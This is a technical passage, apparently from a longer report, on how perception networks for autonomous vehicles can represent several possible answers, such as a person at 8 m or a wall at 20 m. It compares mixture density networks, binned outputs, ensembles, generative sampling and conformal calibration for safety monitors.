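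Raising the level to 99% reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The highest-density region then includes at least part of the person's peak until the peak's weight falls to about 0.008, and the central interval does so until the weight falls to 0.005. Both still exclude a hazard with a probability of one in a thousand, which could easily matter to a vehicle that meets many such scenes a day.

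Another weakness of the highest-density region is that it ranks values by density, not by the total probability of the peak they belong to. If the person's peak has a weight of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, part of it stays in the 95% region. With a standard deviation of 2 m, the same probability forms a lower, broader peak, and the region leaves all of it out. The region is therefore more likely to omit the person when the network locates them less precisely.

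Density also depends on the units. Some depth networks output the inverse of the distance, and on that scale the wall's peak becomes narrower and taller relative to the person's. If the person's peak has a weight of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, it is in the 95% region for distance but not in the 95% region for inverse distance, although both regions describe the same prediction for the same frame. The ends of a central interval convert directly from one scale to the other, so the interval covers the same distances on both.

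Engineers who compare intervals by width alone will tend to choose ones that leave out the hazard. The interval score, which Brehmer and Gneiting trace to Winkler, is a better basis because it also penalises misses in proportion to their distance. At the 95% level, it is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance from the interval to the true value, and lower is better. At a weight of 0.03, the central interval has an expected score of 13.3, while the interval from 18.8 to 21.2 m has one of 15.5. The central interval scores better despite being much wider, because the narrow one incurs a large penalty when a person is at 8 m. But Brehmer and Gneiting also show that the central interval always has the best expected score, and at a weight of 0.02 that interval leaves the person out. The factor of 40 also comes from the 95% level, so it doesn't reflect how harmful a collision would be.

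### Scores made of one number

Many monitors receive a single uncertainty number instead of a range, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Rahman and colleagues list studies of uncertainty estimates for steering, road segmentation, vehicle detection and tracking a camera's motion.

Three numbers are common as confidence scores. The top-class probability is the weight of the most likely answer. The variance measures how far the true value tends to be from the mean. Entropy measures how thinly the probability is spread, and for a continuous distribution it is −∫ p(d) log p(d) dd. If the peaks don't overlap and have the same standard deviation, the total entropy is the entropy of the weights plus the entropy of a single peak. With natural logarithms, the person-or-wall frame has an entropy of 0.61 + 0.73 = 1.34.

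The next table lists this frame with three others. Every peak has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. All four frames have the same top-class probability (0.7), overall standard deviation (5.5 m) and entropy (1.34).

| Possible distances, with weights | Mean | Probability of an obstacle within 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m (0.3) or 20 m (0.7) | 16.4 m | 0.30 |
| 20 m (0.7) or 32 m (0.3) | 23.6 m | practically 0 |
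| 8 m (0.7) or 20 m (0.3) | 11.6 m | 0.70 |
| 12.8 m (0.7) or 24.8 m (0.3) | 16.4 m | 0.04 |

Each of the three scores has the same value in all of these frames, so no threshold on any score or combination of scores can separate them. Adding the mean separates the second and third frames from the first, but it can't separate the first from the fourth, which is its mirror image around 16.4 m. The risk in the fourth frame is about an eighth of the risk in the first.

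Entropy also ignores how far apart the answers are. A single bell curve centred on 20 m with a standard deviation of 0.92 m has the same entropy, 1.34. A monitor with an entropy threshold would therefore treat a slightly blurred view of a wall the same as a three-in-ten chance of a person at 8 m.

A score designed to detect several peaks can also give the wrong answer. *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models* (Sedlmeier, Kölle and colleagues, 2021) studies such scores for networks that predict what will happen next in an environment, so that a system can switch to a safe policy or call a human when distinct futures are possible. Its simplest score is the entropy of the mixture weights, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is easy to compute, but the paper points out that it can be high when there is only one peak. Two components with the same centre and spread form a single peak, but their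 weights can be 0.5 each, which gives the highest possible score.

They therefore propose a second score that compares the components with each other. For every ordered pair of components, they multiply the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, by the weights of both components, then add up the results. Identical components now contribute nothing. For two bell curves with means m₁ and m₂ and equal standard deviation s, the divergence is (m₁ − m₂)²/(2s²), so the person-or-wall frame scores 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 288, or about 121.

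This detects separate peaks better, but it still doesn't measure danger. The harmless frame with walls at 20 and 32 m also scores 121. When the person's weight is 0.03, the score drops to about 17, while an even split between walls at 20 and 25 m scores 25. A threshold between 17 and 25 would stop the vehicle when the uncertainty was between two harmless walls and let it drive on when there was a 3% chance of a person.

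These scores are inadequate because they don't take the 12 m distance into account. The probability of an obstacle within 12 m does, and it is also a single number. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) comes close to this by defining certainty as a lower bound on the probability that the output is correct, and uncertainty as the remainder. This measure is useful to a monitor if the output is a statement about the safety requirement, rather than the network's most likely answer. For "the obstacle is a wall at 20 m", the uncertainty is at least 0.3 whether the alternative is a person at 8 m or a wall at 32 m. For "there is nothing within 12 m", it is at least 0.3 if the alternative is the person at 8 m, but can be close to zero if the alternative is the wall at 32 m.

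### False alarms, missed alarms and impossible distances

The bell-curve interval can cause false alarms even when every predicted distance is safe. Suppose the network predicts an obstacle at 14 m with weight 0.7 or at 26 m with weight 0.3. Both distances leave the vehicle enough room, and the chance of an obstacle within 12 m is about 2 in 100,000. But the bell-curve interval runs from 6.8 to 28.4 m, so the vehicle brakes. The central interval avoids this false alarm because it starts at 13.1 m.

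A central interval can cause false alarms when the dangerous values lie between the peaks. Suppose a reflection in a shop window makes it unclear which pavement a person is on, so the person is equally likely to be 4 m to the left or 4 m to the right of the vehicle's path. The central interval runs from about 4.8 m on the left to 4.8 m on the right and includes the whole lane, although there is almost no chance that the person is in it. The highest-density region covers part of each pavement and excludes the lane. Unnecessary braking can also be dangerous because a following driver may not expect it, and operators who see many false alarms may be tempted to raise the alarm threshold.

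Missed alarms are worse and harder to notice. In 1,000 separate scenes like the one with a weight of 0.03, about 30 have a person within the stopping distance. A monitor that relies on the bell-curve interval or the highest-density region raises no alarm in any of those 30. A silent failure, as Or uses the term, occurs when a system acts with apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world and carries on. Here the network's full prediction was right, but the summary left out the 3% chance that a person was within the stopping distance. Engineers would see no sign of this problem in the other 970 scenes.

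A controller that receives the mean acts on a distance at which there is no obstacle. Or's formula for stopping distance adds the distance covered before the brakes act, the braking distance v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration, and an optional margin. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and no margin, a vehicle at 10 m/s needs 12 m to stop, as in the running example. If the controller picks the highest speed from which the vehicle could still stop in time, it picks 8 m/s for a person at 8 m and 13.2 m/s for a wall at 20 m. For the mean of 16.4 m, it picks 11.8 m/s. That is needlessly slow if the obstacle is the wall, but if it is the person, the vehicle is still moving at about 9 m/s when it reaches them.

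The impossible distance also causes problems for other checks. If a laser scanner measures 20 m, a monitor that compares this with the camera network's mean finds a disagreement of 3.6 m, even though the network gave the wall at 20 m a probability of 0.7. Passing on the most likely answer instead of the mean would remove the disagreement, but it would also leave out the person.

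## How to make a network report several answers

In the examples so far, the network's predictive distribution was correct, but the summary omitted the person. Most perception networks never produce such a distribution, because their output can hold only one answer. To get two, an engineer has to change both the output and the loss, the number that training minimizes.

### What a network learns from squared error

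A distance network usually outputs one number, a, and training lowers the average of (d − a)², where d is the true distance. Over many frames that look the same, this average splits into two parts:

average of (d − a)² = variance of d + (mean of d − a)²

The network can't change the variance, so the best it can do is report the mean, which makes the other part of the error zero. For the person-or-wall frame, reporting the mean of 16.4 m gives an average squared error of 30.5, compared with 43.5 for an output of 20 m and 101 for 8 m. More training data only brings the output closer to the mean. The result assumes a network flexible enough to find the best answer for each input separately, as Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024) point out in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*.

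Training on the absolute error |d − a| teaches the network to report the median instead, which is 19.7 m here. That is at least a possible distance, but it leaves out the person.

A Gaussian output head adds a second number. The network reports a centre m and a standard deviation s, and training lowers the average of

log s + (d − m)² / (2s²)

The minimum is at the mean and standard deviation of the true distances, 16.4 m and 5.5 m, which is the bell-curve summary again.

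### Probabilities over bins

The most direct remedy is to divide the range of distances into bins and output a probability for each. The network gives each bin a score, and a formula called a softmax converts the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The loss is −log of the probability assigned to the bin that contains the true distance. Over many similar frames, the average loss is lowest when each bin's probability equals the share of frames whose true distance falls in that bin. The ideal output for the person-or-wall frame therefore has a probability of 0.3 around 8 m and 0.7 around 20 m. This format can represent any number of peaks.

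Bins add little computing time when the output is a single distance. The 64-bin depth network of Yang and colleagues took 74 ms per street image, compared with 64 ms for their bell-curve network. Going from 32 bins to 64 lowered the relative error from 9.3% to 8.6%, and going to 128 gave almost no further improvement.

The weights of the peaks need more care. Yang and colleagues found that the softmax loss led to confident errors, in that the pixels with the lowest predicted uncertainty were not the ones with the smallest errors. They preferred separate yes-or-no classifiers, which ranked pixels better, but then put the classifiers' raw scores through a softmax. This makes each bin's share proportional to its odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability of "yes". With perfect classifiers, p would be about 0.3 at the centre of the person's peak and 0.7 at the centre of the wall's,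 so the odds would be 0.43 and 2.33. Adding up the bins in each peak gives the person a weight of about 0.2 instead of 0.3, and a true weight of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.004. A builder who needs the weights should instead divide the yes-probabilities by their sum, which keeps the ratio between the peaks.

Blurred labels are also worth checking. Yang and colleagues give partial credit to neighbouring bins so that a near miss is penalised less than a distant one. Their labels are above 0.5 for every depth within 25% of the true one. For an obstacle at 14 m, such labels put some probability on distances under 12 m, which could cause false alarms.

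The number of bins grows exponentially with the number of output variables. With 64 bins per variable, a position on the ground needs 4,096 bins, and a position with a heading needs 262,144.

### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network, which Bishop introduced in 1994, needs far fewer outputs. For an image x and a chosen number of components K, it outputs a weight w, a centre m and a standard deviation s for each component. The predictive distribution is

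p(d | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) × N(d; mₖ(x), sₖ(x))

where N(d; m, s) = exp(−(d − m)²/(2s²)) / (s√(2π)) is the height of the bell curve N(m, s) at d. A softmax supplies the weights. The loss is the negative log-likelihood,

L = −log Σₖ wₖ(x) × N(d; mₖ(x), sₖ(x))

which is small when the predicted density at the true distance is high. If the network outputs the correct two peaks and the obstacle turns out to be a person at exactly 8 m, the density there is 0.24 and the loss is 1.4. The best single bell curve has a density of 0.023 at that point and a loss of 3.8.

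With two components, the network outputs six numbers for each distance in a single pass. It computes the weights from the image, so they can differ between a frame that probably shows a wall and one that probably shows a person. In principle this is what a monitor needs, but training often fails.

### Why the components collapse

To see what goes wrong, it helps to look at how one training example moves the components. Each component receives a share of the responsibility for the true distance d:

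rₖ = wₖ × N(d; mₖ, sₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ × N(d; mⱼ, sⱼ)

and training moves its centre by an amount proportional to

rₖ × (d − mₖ) / sₖ²

Dividing by sₖ² makes narrow components unstable during training. If s falls from 0.5 m to 0.05 m, the same error and the same responsibility give a correction 100 times as large. A component can also settle on a single training example and keep narrowing, so that the loss falls without limit while the network learns nothing useful. If every component is narrow and far from the true distance, the computer rounds the density to zero and the loss becomes infinite. The usual precautions are to compute the sum in logarithms and set a lower limit on s.

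Collapse happens because training corrects each component in proportion to its responsibility for an example. Suppose one component has a weight of 0.99 and has spread out to cover both the person and the wall, with its centre at 16.4 m, and the second has much the same shape but a weight of 0.01. The second component gets about 1% of the responsibility for every example, and so about 1% of the correction. It hardly moves, and the network behaves as if it had a single Gaussian head. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, cite a proof that in every bad local minimum of this loss for Gaussian mixtures, one component covers several true peaks and several components crowd onto a single peak.

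One test measured how often this collapse happens. The true values followed two sine waves with equal probability, and a small network with two components had to learn both. The entropy of the weights should be 0.693 for an even split and is zero after a complete collapse. Over five runs at each of three learning rates, ordinary training gave average entropies of 0.416, 0.555 and 0.413, with a large spread. These averages are almost exactly what would result if two, one and two of the five runs had collapsed completely and the others had succeeded. The same code and data can therefore produce a good network or a useless one depending on the random start, so a builder should train several times and inspect the components each time.

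The remedy of Chen and colleagues is to rescale each component's correction, so that its centre moves in proportion to

(rₖ / wₖ) × (d − mₖ)

Without the division by sₖ², a wide component can take large steps and move out of its position between two peaks. Dividing by wₖ gives even a component with a small weight a full correction. With this change, the entropy in the sine-wave test was 0.693 at all three learning rates, and 10,000 training steps took 9.4 seconds instead of 9.3. Results on real data were mixed. On house prices, the likelihood on unseen data was worse with three of the four optimisers tested, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Predictions of a robot arm's movement were also clearly worse with one optimiser, KFAC. None of the tests used road scenes.

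Even without collapse, a small network may not separate the peaks cleanly. In *Quantum mixture-density network for multimodal probabilistic prediction*, Seo (2025) trained mixture density networks with about 100 parameters on an equation whose solutions split from one value into two and then more. The networks put probability in the empty gap between two sharp peaks, and often added false peaks where there was only one. Seo recommends a quantum circuit instead, partly because an ordinary network's parameter count grows with the square of the number of modes. That growth comes from widening the hidden layers, and a large perception network probably has enough capacity already.

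### Several guesses, with only the closest one corrected

Another approach drops the weights and spreads and trains the network to make K guesses. For each training example, only the guess closest to the true value receives a correction:

L = minₖ (d − aₖ)²

In this method, called winner-takes-all training, the K guesses divide the possible distances into K regions, each made up of the values closest to one guess. Letzelter and colleagues show that each of the best guesses must be the mean of the true values in its region. With two guesses, the network outputs 8 m and 20 m for the person-or-wall frame. It would output the same distances if the person's weight were 0.03, because the output doesn't include the weights.

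Engineers can add a score for each guess and train it to predict the probability that this guess will be the closest to the true value. In this example, ideal training would give scores of 0.3 and 0.7. Each score is the total probability for the region of values closest to that guess, but it doesn't show how the probability is spread within the region. This matters if the region extends across the 12 m limit. Letzelter and colleagues therefore place a smooth bump of probability on each guess and cut it off at the region's borders, so that the region's total probability still equals its score. They choose the bump's width using validation data.

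Training chooses the guesses to minimize squared error, so a network with too few of them can again average different answers together and miss a rare one. Suppose the obstacle is either a person at 8 m, with weight 0.03, or a wall at 20 m or 25 m, with equal weights. Guesses at 8 m and 22.5 m give an average squared error of 6.3, while guesses at 19.3 m and 25 m give 4.3. Training therefore places both guesses near the walls, and neither is near the person. A third guess would cover the person in this frame, so the number of guesses should exceed the largest number of modes the builder expects.

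*Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (Makansi, Ilg and colleagues, 2019) shows that spare guesses cause problems. A guess that starts far from every true value is never the closest, so it gets no correction and stays in an arbitrary place. A common fix is to give all the other guesses a small correction too, but this pulls the spare ones towards the overall mean. In the running example, they would gather at 16.4 m and look like a third answer.

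### The sampling-and-fitting method

Makansi and colleagues gradually reduced the number of guesses corrected for each true value. At the start of training, every guess moves towards each true value. Later, only the closest half moves, then a smaller group, and finally only the closest guess. After each reduction, some guesses are no longer held in the middle, between the peaks, and can move to a peak of their own.

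One test compared three training schemes on a simulated crossroads with a car and a pedestrian. The network had to predict both positions 20 frames ahead, and the true probabilities were known. The earth mover's distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. It was 1.89 for the new training scheme, 2.82 for the scheme that also makes small corrections to the losing guesses, and 3.94 for plain winner-takes-all. Yet plain winner-takes-all had the lowest error when only the best guess counted. A best-guess score doesn't penalise bad guesses, so it is a poor way to choose a network for a monitor.

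A small second network then turns the guesses into a distribution. It assigns each guess (there are 40 in the crossroads test) partly to each of four components. A component's weight is its average share of the guesses, its centre is the weighted average of their positions, and its spread is calculated from how far apart those guesses are. Finally, Makansi and colleagues drop the winner-takes-all loss and train both networks together on the negative log-likelihood. The components are already spread over the peaks by then, so they are less likely to collapse.

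The table compares the full method with simpler outputs on the crossroads and on drone footage of a university campus, where the predictions are for five seconds ahead. Lower values are better in every column.

| Output | Crossroads, negative log-likelihood | Crossroads, earth mover's distance | Campus, negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 26.13 | 2.43 | 9.88 |
| One bin per pixel | 9.73 | 2.36 | 9.35 |
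| Mixture density network | 9.20 | 1.83 | 9.71 |
| Sampling and fitting | 8.33 | 1.57 | 9.33 |

The mixture density network in this comparison started from the same gradual training but still collapsed often, so the second network seems to help. On the real footage, however, the method beat plain bins by only 0.02. It also missed a right turn that was rare in the training data and did poorly on cars, which appeared in few scenes. A person in the road may be just as rare in a training set, so better training of the components does not remove the need to collect such cases.

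Other fields have run into the same problems. According to *A Framework for Obtaining Accurate Posteriors of Strong Gravitational Lensing Parameters* (2022), on astronomical images, networks tend to ignore added components and predict a single bell curve. Reducing each image to a few numbers before fitting the mixture made this less likely. *Compote* (2026), on recommender systems, uses a softened winner-takes-all loss that gradually hardens during training.

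### A loss that matches the shape of a whole batch

In *Beyond the Mean*, Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues (2026) tried to recover two peaks without a mixture. Their main task was to predict how badly an image classifier would do on a given image, measured as one minus the probability it gave to the correct class. On harder image collections, these errors cluster at two levels, low for easy images and high for hard ones, and a network trained on squared error predicts a medium level that few images have.

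Their loss adds a term to the usual error:

L = prediction error + α × distance between the distribution of predictions and the distribution of true values

Both distributions come from the current batch of 64 training examples. The distance between them is the earth mover's distance or a closely related measure, and each term is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Some versions also penalise predictions that cover too narrow a range. The experiments compared these losses with squared error, a Gaussian head, quantile regression and a five-component mixture density network on 17 datasets, from synthetic curves to image collections.

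The version with α = 1 performed as follows on the four image collections with two-peaked errors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Training method | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.552 | 1.114 |
| Mixture density network | 0.320 | 1.254 |
| Earth mover's loss, α = 1 | 0.301 | 1.208 |

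The paper reports a 45% improvement over squared error, but the improvement over the mixture density network is 6%. On a separate measure of how two-peaked the predictions were, the mixture density network came closer to the truth than the new loss did (off by 0.035, against 0.073). It also had the lowest prediction error and the closest overall distribution on a dataset with three peaks. The paper's claim that the new loss "strictly dominates" mixture density networks is therefore too strong. The result also depends on α. When Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues tuned it to lower the combined loss, the divergence rose back to 0.529.

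They see the mixture density network's large prediction error as a sign of unstable training. On the synthetic data, its error was 3.82, compared with 2.62 for the Gaussian head. But a random draw from a perfectly correct distribution has √2 times the error of predicting the mean, or about 3.7 here. The new loss at α = 1 had an error of 3.65. A network that outputs one of two equally good answers will have a large error even if its training was stable.

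The more basic problem for a safety monitor is that this network outputs one number per image. Suppose 100 frames look alike, but 30 show a person at 8 m and 70 show a wall at 20 m. The network could match this distribution by reporting 8 m for 30 frames and 20 m for 70, but it can't distinguish the frames that contain a person, so it would report the wall's distance for about 70% of them. The loss helps get the spread of many predictions right, but it doesn't give a monitor the list of possible answers it needs for each frame.

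### What agreement in an ensemble means

An ensemble needs no new loss function because each member trains in the ordinary way. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks* (Kristiadi, Däubener and Fischer, 2019) describes the averaged output as a mixture with equal, fixed weights, whereas a mixture density network's weights depend on the input. Ten members need ten times as much computation to train and run. Their votes can only represent weights in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse when the answer "person" has a weight of 0.03.

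Disagreement among ensemble members points to gaps in their training rather than to an ambiguous scene, so the members can agree even when the scene is ambiguous. If all ten train on squared error and have seen plenty of person-or-wall frames, each will report about 16.4 m. With Gaussian heads, each will report a mean of 16.4 m and a standard deviation of 5.5 m. Adding members won't produce a second peak, because each of them learns the same average.

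Members can also share a mistake. If the people who labelled the training images marked pale coats as wall, or if the data contained no pale coats, every member may report a wall at 20 m. Suppose each of ten members misses the person in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, all ten would miss together once in ten billion frames. But if half of each member's misses come from a shared gap in the data, all ten miss together in at least 5% of frames, with no disagreement for the monitor to detect. In a real case, the five TaxiNet networks sometimes agreed on a wrong position.

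Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute for an ensemble that requires training only one network. It runs the same image through that network many times, switching off random parts each time. In the crossroads test of Makansi and colleagues, the resulting guesses were nearly identical, and the error of the best guess was 41.8, compared with 7 to 10 for the winner-takes-all methods. Running 32 passes per image also slowed the depth network of Yang and colleagues from 74 ms to 540 ms, without improving its uncertainty estimates on street scenes.

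An ensemble is most useful when each member can already predict several peaks. If the members are mixture density networks, the peaks within one member show which outcomes are plausible given the scene, while differences between members show uncertainty that training did not resolve.

### Samples from a generative model

A generative model draws random samples from the predicted distribution instead of giving a formula for it. For the person-or-wall frame, an ideal model would return a distance near 8 m in 30% of runs and near 20 m in the rest. Sampling suits outputs with many dimensions, such as a pedestrian's path over the next five seconds, where bins are impractical and mixtures become hard to fit.

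Diffusion models are the best-known current type. During training, a program adds random noise to the true value, and the network learns to estimate the original from the noisy value, the noise level and the image. To draw a sample, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The loss is usually squared error, so each estimate is the mean of the values that fit the current noisy one. While the noise is heavy, this mean is close to 16.4 m. Once the noisy value has drifted towards 8 m, only the person's distance fits, and the estimate moves to 8 m.

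Finding a low-weight mode can take many samples. The chance that n samples all miss a mode of weight w is (1 − w)ⁿ. If the mode representing a person has weight 0.3, ten samples all miss it 3% of the time. If its weight is 0.03, twenty samples all miss it 54% of the time, and getting that below 1% takes 152 samples. If each sample needs 20 passes through the network, 152 samples need about 3,000 passes for one frame. A computer can run many of them in parallel, but a vehicle may not have the hardware or the time.

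The share of samples in a mode estimates its weight, but this estimate is only as good as the model. Like the other methods, a generative model can miss a rare mode if its training data contained too few examples of it, and drawing more samples will not reveal the mode. Makansi and colleagues note that conditional variational autoencoders, an older type of generative model, provide samples of the future but no complete distribution. Some monitors, including the diffusion-based GenQPM, work directly from samples, so they do not need the complete distribution.

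### Choosing a method

For a single distance, bins are a good first choice because they can show any number of peaks, need only one forward pass and have no components to collapse. For a position on the ground or a future location, a mixture density network is more compact, and the gradual procedure of Makansi and colleagues is a good way to start training it. A few extra ensemble members are worth adding to either method if computing time allows, because a single network's output gives little indication that a scene is unlike its training data. Whatever the method, the weights can't be trusted as probabilities until someone has checked them against real frequencies on held-out frames.

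| Method | Number of modes | Output dimension | Computing time | Can the monitor trust the mode weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | Any, if the bins are narrower than the gaps | One, sometimes two | One pass | After calibration, if the builder normalises them correctly |
| Mixture density network | Up to the chosen number, often fewer after a collapse | One to several | One pass | After calibration, and only if the components stayed apart |
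| Several guesses, closest corrected | Up to the number of guesses, but rare modes may get none | Several | One pass | Not without trained scores |
| Sampling and fitting | Up to the chosen number (four in the tests) | Two in the tests | One pass through a slightly larger network | More than with a plain mixture, but rare modes may be missing |
| Ensemble of single-answer networks | Up to the number of members, and only where training left the answer open | Any | One pass per member | No, the weights are votes |
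| Generative model | Any, with enough samples | Many, such as a whole path | Often many passes per sample | After calibration, with well over 100 samples for rare modes |

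## How to calibrate prediction sets that come in several pieces

A 95% region computed directly from a network's output contains the true value 95% of the time only if the weights and widths of the peaks are right, and often they aren't. In *Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving*, Chen, Bhadani and Head (2024) trained a network to predict six possible paths for each road user over the next five seconds, with a region around each path. On real traffic data, regions meant to contain 90% of the true positions contained 78%. Only 31% of road users stayed inside the regions around one predicted path for the full five seconds.

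Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out cases to correct the size of such regions, without retraining the network.

### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, set it out in roughly these steps:

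1. Choose a score s(x, d) that measures how badly a distance d fits the network's output for an image x. The simplest is the gap between d and the network's single estimate.
2. Compute the score of the true distance in every calibration case, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take as the threshold q the score at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted miss rate. With 1,000 cases and a target of 95%, k is 951.
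4. For a new image, keep every distance d with s(x, d) ≤ q.

The position is slightly higher than 95% of n because the new case counts too. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list, so the chance that it lands at or below place k is at least 1 − α. Romano and colleagues also show that, if no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

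This argument doesn't require an accurate network. A poor network produces larger sets, but the coverage stays on target. Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, tested this on medical data by giving a Bayesian model a deliberately bad starting assumption. The model's own 80% intervals contained the true value only 49.2% of the time, and conformal calibration raised this to 80.0%.

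### How the score decides the shape

Suppose every calibration case looks like the person-or-wall frame, with a weight of 0.3 on the person at 8 m and 0.7 on the wall at 20 m. If the score is the distance from the mean, |d − 16.4|, walls score about 3.6 m and people about 8.4 m. The 95% threshold falls among the people's scores, at 8.9 m, so the set runs from 7.5 to 25.3 m. It extends more than 4 m beyond the wall's usual position because the score treats errors in both directions alike.

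The score can instead be the distance from the nearest predicted mode, min(|d − 8|, |d − 20|). 95% of the cases have a score of at most 0.98 m, so the set has two pieces, from 7.0 to 9.0 m and from 19.0 to 21.0 m. With the same data and coverage, the total width drops from 17.8 m to 3.9 m.

Chen and colleagues used such a score for their road users, measuring errors from whichever of the six predicted paths was closest to the true one. When they used straight-line distance as the error and a calibration method that allows for dependence between time steps, the share of paths covered in full at the 90% target rose from 31% to 93%. The average region was less than a third as large as the network's own. Dividing each error by the network's predicted spread should help when some peaks are wider than others, but it gave 86% coverage and regions over 100 times as large as those from straight-line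 distance alone, so predicted spreads are worth testing before they go into a score.

The reported sizes make the method look a little better than it is. A path counts as covered if it stays inside the regions around any one of the six predictions, but the reported size includes only one prediction's regions, and a planner would have to avoid all six. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring only the best mode discards information about the distribution. The score doesn't use the weights, so a prediction with a weight of 0.01 gets regions as wide as one with a weight of 0.9.

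### Conformalized quantile regression

A better-known score comes from conformalized quantile regression (CQR). The network learns to output two distances for each image, a lower one that the true distance should fall below in 2.5% of cases and an upper one that it should exceed in 2.5%. The loss for the lower output adds 0.975 for every metre the output is too high and 0.025 for every metre it is too low, which pushes the output down. The loss for the upper output swaps these two weights.

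If the outputs are L and U, the score is

s(x, d) = max(L − d, d − U)

which is negative inside the range and positive outside it. Calibration then gives the range from L − q to U + q. If the network's ranges are too narrow, q is positive and widens them, and if they are too wide, q is negative.

CQR works well when the amount of noise varies between cases. On simulated data with a 90% target, Romano and colleagues got an average interval length of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for split conformal prediction with a fixed width. But CQR always produces one unbroken range. For the person-or-wall frame, CQR with ideal outputs gives the central interval again, from 7.3 to 20.9 m. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on calibrated regions for outputs with several variables, calls CQR inefficient for distributions with several peaks.

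The gap may not matter for a monitor that only checks whether something is too close. Romano and colleagues describe a version that calibrates the two ends of the range separately, so a builder could allow a miss rate of 1% at the lower end. Even with a weight of 0.03 on the person, the range would then start at about 7.8 m, well inside the 12 m stopping distance.

### Density as the score

The predicted density can also serve as the score, with its sign reversed so that unlikely distances score high. The set then has the form of a highest-density region, but its cut-off comes from the calibration cases. Nobody has to specify the number of pieces in advance. Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern (2020) develop two methods based on this idea in *CD-split and HPD-split*.

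Both deal with a problem that arises when the same cut-off is used for all images. Suppose 96% of frames are clear, with a single predicted peak that has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and 4% are foggy, with a single peak that has a standard deviation of 5 m. The foggy peak is a tenth as high, so a common cut-off excludes much more of it. At 95% coverage overall, the sets contain the true distance in 97% of clear frames but only 40% of foggy ones.

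CD-split puts images into groups whose predicted densities call for similar cut-offs, and calibrates each group separately. HPD-split changes the score instead. For a distance d it adds up the predicted probability of all distances y whose density is no higher:

H(x, d) = ∫ p(y | x) dy, over all y with p(y | x) ≤ p(d | x)

If the network's predicted distribution is correct, H for the true distance is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, in both fog and clear weather. One threshold near 0.05 therefore works for every image, and the set keeps the distances with H above it. In the person-or-wall frame, H for a person at exactly 8 m is about 0.44 when the person's weight is 0.3. When the weight is 0.03, H is 0.038, so the set excludes 8 m.

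HPD-split has fewer settings to tune than CD-split, which Izbicki and colleagues say can be unstable, but it needs a numerical integration for every calibration case. *Flexible Conformal Highest Predictive Conditional Density Sets* (2024) proposes a simpler adjustment that needs only the density, although for a single distance divided into 64 bins the integration is just a short sum. Using a full distribution doesn't guarantee separate pieces. For example, conformalized histogram regression calibrates the shortest unbroken interval, as *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

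Wu and colleagues compared these shapes on artificial data in which every case had two equally likely answers 4 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. At a target of 80%, split conformal prediction around a single estimate gave an average width of 4.82, CQR gave 4.67, and the two density-based methods gave 2.06 and 2.07. The model already assumed a mixture, and both peaks were large in every case, so the test shows how much a good density estimate shrinks the prediction set but not whether a network would detect a rare peak.

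A piece of the set vanishes all at once when the cut-off rises above the weaker peak. If that peak represents a person and is about as high as the cut-off, the choice of calibration cases may determine whether the set includes the person at all.

### Fitting convex shapes

A density-based region for positions on the ground can have any outline, which makes it hard for a path planner to use. *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a few simple convex shapes, which are shapes that contain the straight line between any two of their points. The method needs two separate sets of calibration cases and a predictor that gives only one answer.

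1. **Density estimation.** For each case in the first set, subtract the predicted position from the true one. Put a small bell-shaped bump on each of these errors and add the bumps up to get a density. Then divide the plane into grid cells and collect them, densest first, until they hold the target probability.
2. **Clustering.** Group the collected cells by the nearest peak of the density. An algorithm called mean shift finds the peaks by moving uphill from many starting points, so the builder doesn't have to choose their number.
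3. **Shape fitting.** Around each group, fit the smallest ellipse, rectangle or convex hull that contains it. (A convex hull is the outline that a rubber band would make around the points.) Each shape k has a function fₖ(z) that is negative for errors z inside the shape, zero on its edge and positive outside. For an ellipse with centre c, it is (z − c)ᵀQ(z − c) − 1, where the matrix Q sets the size and direction.
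4. **Calibration.** Rescale each function by a constant aₖ so that the values for different shapes are comparable, and use the smallest one as the score: s(z) = minₖ aₖ fₖ(z). Apply split conformal prediction to this score on the second set. The threshold q then enlarges or shrinks every shape, and the final region is all of them together, placed around the new prediction.

Taking the minimum in the last step allows the prediction set to have separate pieces, since the true position only has to be inside one shape. The second data set is necessary because the shapes were fitted to the first, so errors measured on the first would make the shapes look better than they are.

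Tumu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle at a junction. It drove straight for half a second, then went left, right or straight on with equal probability. The predictor computed the vehicle's future path by holding its current speed and rate of turn constant. They split 10,000 runs about equally among two calibration sets and a test set.

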